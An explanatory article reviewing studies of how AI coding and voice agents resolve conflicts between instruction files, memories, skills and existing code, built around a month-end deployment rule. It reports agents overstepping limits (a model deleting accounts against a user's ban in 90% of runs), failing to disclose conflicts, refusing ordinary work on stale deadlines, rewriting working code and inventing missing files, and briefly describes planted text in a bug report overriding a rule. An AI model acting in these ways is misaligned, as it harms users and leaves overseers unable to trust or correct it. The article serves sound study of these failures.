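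The explicit rule had a larger but uneven effect. The table gives the share of decided runs in which each model followed the skill, without the rule and then with it.

| Model | Factual | Format | Procedural | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

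The two stronger models still broke the rule in up to 17% of runs, depending on the type of conflict. Llama-3.1-8B broke it in more than half of the factual and procedural conflicts. A sentence in the prompt can therefore make a model more likely to favor one source, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The last cell of the table is the most worrying. Without the rule, GPT-OSS-20B usually refused to delete accounts or migrate databases when the user had forbidden it. With the rule, it took the forbidden action in 90% of runs. The rule was one added sentence that didn't mention safety or permissions, and a developer might write it just to stop an agent from using an old server address. The problem is that the rule was too broad, since the model followed it as written.

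In 89% of all runs, the model did not tell the user about the conflict. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the classifier looked for certain words and could miss a disclosure phrased differently. When models acted through a tool call, 98.8% of the calls came with no text. Pandey tested single requests, and an agent in longer use might mention the conflict later. The explicit rule seems to have made disclosure even rarer in GPT-OSS-20B. Among runs where that model wrote text, it stopped to ask the user in 31 of 79 without the rule and 11 of 53 with it.

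These are small, older models, so current frontier models may handle the conflicts better. Pandey also wrote and reviewed all the scenarios alone. The result for permission conflicts comes from only 13 scenarios, though the change was far too large to be noise between runs.

### Blanket rules and selective ones

A general precedence rule may mostly change how readily a model acts, without helping it tell which conflicts call for restraint. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern when they varied the system prompts of 13 models and measured which requests they refused. The two researchers separated a model's judgement from its general willingness to refuse:

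d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, so that d′ is about 2.56 and c is 0. A stricter prompt raises these rates to 95% and 18%. The model looks safer because it refuses more readily (c has fallen), but it is no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′ is unchanged). Gupta and Tanwisuth found mostly this kind of change. All 13 models were more likely to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, while effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. Their results for the three frontier models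 rest on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Refusing harmful requests is a different task from choosing between two stored texts, but the parallel suggests that a precedence rule should name the conflicts it covers. For the agents in Pandey's tests, a developer could write that the agent should follow the skill for addresses, commands and report formats, but must ask before doing anything the user has forbidden. Pandey didn't test such a rule. He argues that the restrictive instruction is the safer default when an action can't be undone, because the agent can still take the action later. He also recommends that software compare the memories and skills before the model reads them, so that it can ask the user about any contradiction.

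### Claude Code and Alibaba's voice assistant

Claude Code gives no instruction file priority over another. According to Anthropic, it joins them into one text, with the organisation's file first, then the user's personal file, then the project's files. If two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". In Pandey's tests, text nearer the task often had an advantage, so the project's files, which come last, might too, but those tests didn't include Claude. The model could also see the month-end rule in CLAUDE.md and the typo exception in its own notes, with no indication of which one applies. Anthropic advises users to keep their files consistent, and the prompt audit can find contradictions.

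Joining the files keeps a more specific file from silently removing a general one. The exception is AGENTS.md, which Claude Code reads by default only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. Suppose the company keeps the month-end rule in AGENTS.md, and a developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md that contains only a preference for short replies. Claude then stops reading AGENTS.md in that developer's sessions, so the rule is lost even though the two files don't conflict. A setting makes Claude read both.

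Alibaba took the opposite approach in a prototype called Voice Harness. According to *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the prototype resolves conflicts in a fixed order:

1. Core interaction rules.
2. The user's current explicit request.
3. The user's stored preferences.
4. The assistant's profile, which describes its character.

Long-term memory supplies facts and is not ranked in this order, so that remembered content does not override rules on tools, permissions and safety. What the user says now replaces an older memory. The prototype also keeps preferences the user stated separate from attributes it inferred, and it updates an inferred attribute only after several sessions support the change.

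This order comes close to ranking by author, and it puts the agent's notes below everything the user has said. But Alibaba built the prototype on Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, not the released 3.1 model, and its evaluation measured how well the system divides tasks between a fast voice model and a slower background agent, not whether the assistant follows the order.

The order would also let "Publish version 4.2" override the release agent's month-end rule if the software had stored the rule as a preference, because a current request outranks a stored preference. The company would have to put the rule among the core rules, along with any other instruction that should survive an ordinary request.

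Even when an agent treats memory as fact, a stored fact can work like a permission. "Typo fixes can go live at month-end" reads like a statement about the company, but a model that accepts it has no reason to wait. The agent should instead store what happened: "On 30 October 2026, after checking with accounts, the user approved one typo fix." On 29 January, that record would give the agent a good reason to ask about the new fix, but not to deploy it.

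## When a protected instruction is wrong or out of date

Suppose that in December 2026 the accounts department moves to a new bookkeeping system. An outside supplier hosts it, so it keeps working when the company's own software goes down, and a month-end deployment can no longer interrupt the closing of the books. Nobody updates the release skill, so the locked line "Never deploy on the last working day of the month" still blocks safe releases.

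### The case against protection

When a user makes a mistake in a protected instruction, the lock stops the agent from correcting it. Someone could type "last" instead of "first" in the month-end rule, and the agent would hold releases on the wrong day until a person noticed. Correct instructions also go out of date as circumstances change. An employee who kept running into a pointless rule would probably complain, but an agent reads the rule in every session, for every member of the team, and may never mention it.

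Many users don't maintain their instruction files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after being added. If the user doesn't update the file and the agent isn't allowed to, the error stays. The agent may also know more than the user did when writing the instruction, since it may have read a much newer version of the code.

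### Forty projects with an outdated file

Xu and Wu measured how agents handle such a file. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The existing code followed one convention and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might use Python's logging system while the file contained the instruction "Use print() for progress messages". Each feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds that included how to store money and how to signal errors. For each kind, the two conventions were swapped in some projects, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, couldn't explain the results.

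Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, added the features. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with no changes and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever the documentation conflicted with it, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

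| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

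Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict but followed the file anyway. In one reply it wrote that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the working code were the mistake. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

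The earlier study *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference for the written standard in all 39 trials where it contradicted the code, even when it called for worse code.

These results support the complaint about outdated text, but unlocking the file would not have helped much. Both agents could already edit files without approval, but they followed this one because they treated it as correct.

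### How a defence against injected text causes this

Xu and Wu trace the failure to the instruction hierarchy, the trained ordering that ranks instructions above tool output. The software delivers the instruction file as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Ranking tool output low protects users from text that strangers plant in web pages and files. For instance, it should stop someone from cancelling the month-end rule with a comment in a bug report. But code that contradicts an outdated instruction also arrives as tool output, so the model discounts it too.

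The ordering correctly sets whose commands the model should follow, but it shouldn't decide what the model believes. An agent can refuse every command it finds in a source file and still accept that the file uses logging. The added sentence avoids the problem because it is itself an instruction, so the agent obeys the user by following the code.

The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A clear instruction to prefer the code might have worked regardless of what caused the original behaviour, and Xu and Wu didn't vary how the software delivered the file.

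### Whether the sentence weakens deliberate rules

Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was the outdated source. Suppose instead that a team has just decided to replace print with logging and has written "Use logging" in the file, but hasn't converted the old modules. The file is newer than the code, and an agent that follows it does what the team wants. With the added sentence, the agent would presumably write more print calls and set the migration back. The feature requests in the experiment didn't mention conventions, so an agent could have seen much the same project in either situation.

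The month-end rule is at less risk because it isn't a coding convention. Still, an agent could read the sentence broadly. If an old script scheduled a release for the last day of each month, the agent might treat the script as existing practice and follow it instead of the rule.

A narrower instruction would be safer: "Where this file describes the code, trust the code. Where it tells you what to do, follow it. Report any conflict." Nobody has tested this wording, and it works only if the agent can tell a description from a command. For coding conventions, the version history would help, because a line that is newer than the code it contradicts is probably deliberate, while a line that predates a change in the code is probably out of date.

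### Descriptions and commands

A description is about how things are, so evidence can refute it. If the file lists twelve modules and the folder contains fourteen, the file is wrong. A command such as "don't deploy at month-end" expresses what somebody wants, so evidence that three developers disobeyed it last year doesn't refute it.

Grammar is a poor guide to whether an instruction is a request or a description. "Use print() for progress messages" sounds like a command, but its author may only have been recording how the code looked at the time. It is more useful to ask what would make the line wrong. The agent can check this itself if the answer is in a file or in a program's behaviour, but it has to ask the user if the answer depends on what they want.

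Many lines combine the two.

| Line | What changed | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Run `make test` before tagging" | The company renamed the command | Run the new command and tell the user |
| "Never deploy on the last working day of the month, because accounts closes its books" | An outage no longer affects accounts | Keep to the rule and ask whether the user still needs it |
| The same line | Accounts now closes its books on the first working day | Keep to the rule, and also ask before deploying on the first working day |
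| "Until accounts has its new system, never deploy on the last working day of the month" | The new system is in use | Confirm that it is, deploy, and tell the user |

When the stated reason for a rule no longer holds, the user has a good reason to reconsider the rule, but it still applies. The user may have had several reasons and written down only one. Other people may also rely on the rule, such as support staff who take that day off. The agent can use the stated reason to be more careful than the rule requires, as in the third row, because asking a question takes little effort. It shouldn't use the reason to be less careful unless the user wrote the condition into the rule, as in the last row.

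A sound rule can also give the wrong result when the facts it depends on are out of date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, describes a personal repository in which a rule required agents to stop and ask before non-essential work when a deadline was near. When he replayed old tasks, the agents compared an old list of deadlines with the current date and declined the work in 7 of 30 runs. The remedy is to correct the facts and leave the rule alone.

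### Skills after a software release

Evidence can refute descriptions, so it seems reasonable to let agents correct them. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. Each skill in the study explains how to use one version of a software project. After a new release, some lines are wrong, but the skill still loads normally and nothing warns the agent.

The researchers took 105 releases from 57 projects and identified the skill lines that each release had made obsolete, with a median of 92 per release. Six models received the old skills and the official record of code changes, and had to update whatever was out of date while leaving the rest alone. The score was

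F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

where G is the set of obsolete lines and R the set of lines the agent removed or revised. Suppose an agent changes 120 lines, including 70 of 92 obsolete ones. It has dealt with 76% of the stale text, but only 58% of its changes were on target, and its score is 140/212, or 66%.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 69.7%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest, 29.9%, and caught only 22.6% of the obsolete lines. GPT-5.4 caught the most (74.6%), but 44% of the lines it changed were not listed as obsolete. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the models which files were affected raised the average score only from 32.8% to 45.0%, so much of the difficulty was in picking the right lines within a file.

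These models date from early 2026, and the score counts a harmless rewording as an error. Duan and colleagues also chose only releases that had made skills stale, so the study doesn't show how often releases do this. Even so, neither a full lock nor free editing suits a stale skill. A lock would leave every obsolete line in place. Free editing would fix many of them but also change valid lines, possibly including a user's rule. This is another reason to keep commands in their own protected file and let the agent update the descriptions.

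### Random rules and curated ones

Protecting exact wording makes sense only if the wording matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found reason to doubt that it does. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 software bugs that it had fixed in one or two of three earlier attempts. It fixed 50.0% with no rule file, and 63.8% with either a hand-picked set of good rules or three rule files drawn at random from those that developers had published. They suggest that simply having instructions makes the model work more carefully.

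The benefit of rule files is uncertain. None of the seven kinds, taken individually, was significantly better than no file. All seven were also compared with the same baseline, so a baseline score that was low by chance would have made them all look good. In another experiment in the same paper, the agent solved an average of 60.3% of the tasks without rules over three runs. Against that baseline, either set would gain only 3.5 points. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex.

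Neither study is good evidence about the month-end rule, because both measured only whether code was correct. The hand-picked rules were also general advice, such as "handle edge cases", that a capable model mostly follows anyway. Content mattered much more in the skills that Guo and colleagues studied. Restoring the parts the model wouldn't have written recovered much of the lost performance.

Zhang and colleagues expect models to learn advice on how to code from training, but not an organisation's priorities, which training cannot provide. Their test of 18 separate rules weakly supports this. Removing a rule clearly lowered the pass rate in three cases, all prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and raised it in four, all positive advice. This pattern is based on 35 tasks and disappears with a stricter threshold for what counts as an effect. It still suggests that users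 lose little by letting an agent trim general advice, and should save protection for private facts and decisions.

### A month-end release under the new accounts system

On Friday 29 January 2027, a developer asks the agent to publish version 4.2. The agent has read the announcement of the new accounts system, but the user hasn't mentioned the rule. It has several options.

| Response | If the rule is obsolete | If the rule is still needed |
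|---|---|---|
| Obey silently | The release waits until Monday, and the same happens at later month-ends | No harm |
| Deviate silently | The release goes out, but the obsolete line stays | Possible disruption, with no warning to anyone |
| Edit the rule and deploy | The release goes out, and later ones do too | Possible disruption now and at every later month-end |
| Deviate and report | The release goes out, and the user can correct the file | Possible disruption, which the user learns about afterwards |
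| Stop and ask | The release waits for an answer | A short interruption |

Let p be the probability that the rule is obsolete, D the cost of a needless delay and L the cost of wrongly deploying. Obeying has an expected cost of pD, and deviating has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Deviating is therefore cheaper only if

p > L / (L + D)

If a delay loses 3 hours of work and a disrupted month-end loses 100, the agent would have to be more than 97% sure that the rule is obsolete before deviating from it. The announcement alone doesn't justify that much confidence. If asking takes 15 minutes and gets a prompt, correct answer, it loses less time on average than obeying once the probability that the rule is obsolete exceeds about 8%, and less than deviating until that probability reaches 99.75%. These numbers are invented, but asking is the best option over a wide range of probabilities whenever the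 possible harm is much greater than the time spent asking.

Deviating from an instruction and reporting it afterwards works better when mistakes are easy to reverse, because a report doesn't undo an outage. If the agent is unsure whether an old instruction about print is still right, it can follow the existing code instead in a draft and report the conflict, and a reviewer can change the calls back in minutes. Claude Code tends to obey the instruction file and report the conflict, which is also acceptable in a draft as long as somebody reads the report before merging.

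Editing the instruction is the agent's worst choice, because a mistaken edit carries over into later sessions and removes the original wording that might have revealed the mistake. The agent can instead propose a change for the user to approve and follow the existing instruction in the meantime.

If nobody answers, the release should wait until Monday. Waiting can itself be dangerous, for example if attackers are already using a flaw that the release would fix. The agent can then prepare the fix and contact anyone entitled to suspend the rule, such as the head of accounts, but protecting the rule means some harm may occur before a person replies. The user can reduce this risk by writing an exception for security fixes in advance.

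Some models don't stop when they should. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld facts that a task required, some models said they were blocked in every trial, while others never did and instead guessed a value or invented the missing file. A company should test whether its own model stops, or have a hook refuse month-end deployments until an authorised person lifts the block.

### Review dates, recorded reasons and audits

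The release agent happened to see the announcement. To avoid relying on luck, the user could store three details with the rule:

- Reason: accounts closes its books that day and can't have an outage.
- Contact: the head of accounts.
- Review: 30 June 2027, or when accounts changes its system.

When the review date passes, the rule should stay in force while the software reminds the user to check it. Automatic expiry suits only rules that the user meant to be temporary. Any other rule would lose its protection if the user was too busy to renew it.

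For the agent to notice that a reason no longer holds, the reason has to be in the text the model reads, not in a comment that Claude Code strips from CLAUDE.md. The review date can go in the header of a rule file, but another program has to read it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses only the header field that limits a rule to certain files, and removes the header before it loads the rule.

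For rules that guard against a model's mistakes, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version made the mistake and a date to retest by repeating the original task without the rule. He replayed five past failures, with and without their fixes, in 30 sessions that took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. But with only three runs per condition, a mistake that occurs 30% of the time has a 34% chance of not appearing (0.7³). The method also can't show whether the month-end rule is obsolete, because that rule depends on how the accounts department works, which a newer model doesn't change.

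Audits can find some of the remaining faults. Claude Code's prompt audit looks for contradictions, instructions written for older models, and references to missing files or commands. It proposes edits without applying them, which suits user-written text because the agent does the tedious searching and the user still decides what changes.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a similar monthly audit of his own on 47 statements he knew were stale. A single run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half, and three runs together found 64%. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct, so the reports are worth reading, but a clean report doesn't mean the file is up to date. Nine runs across three models found 30 of the 37 stale statements that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that required knowledge of the project's history to detect.

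The change in the accounts department might not be recorded in the project's files or history, so an audit of them could miss it. A help page from Anthropic recommends that people also skim their instruction files every quarter and delete stale lines. But an engineer who skims the file may know no more about accounts than the agent does, so the reminder to check the month-end rule should also go to the head of accounts.
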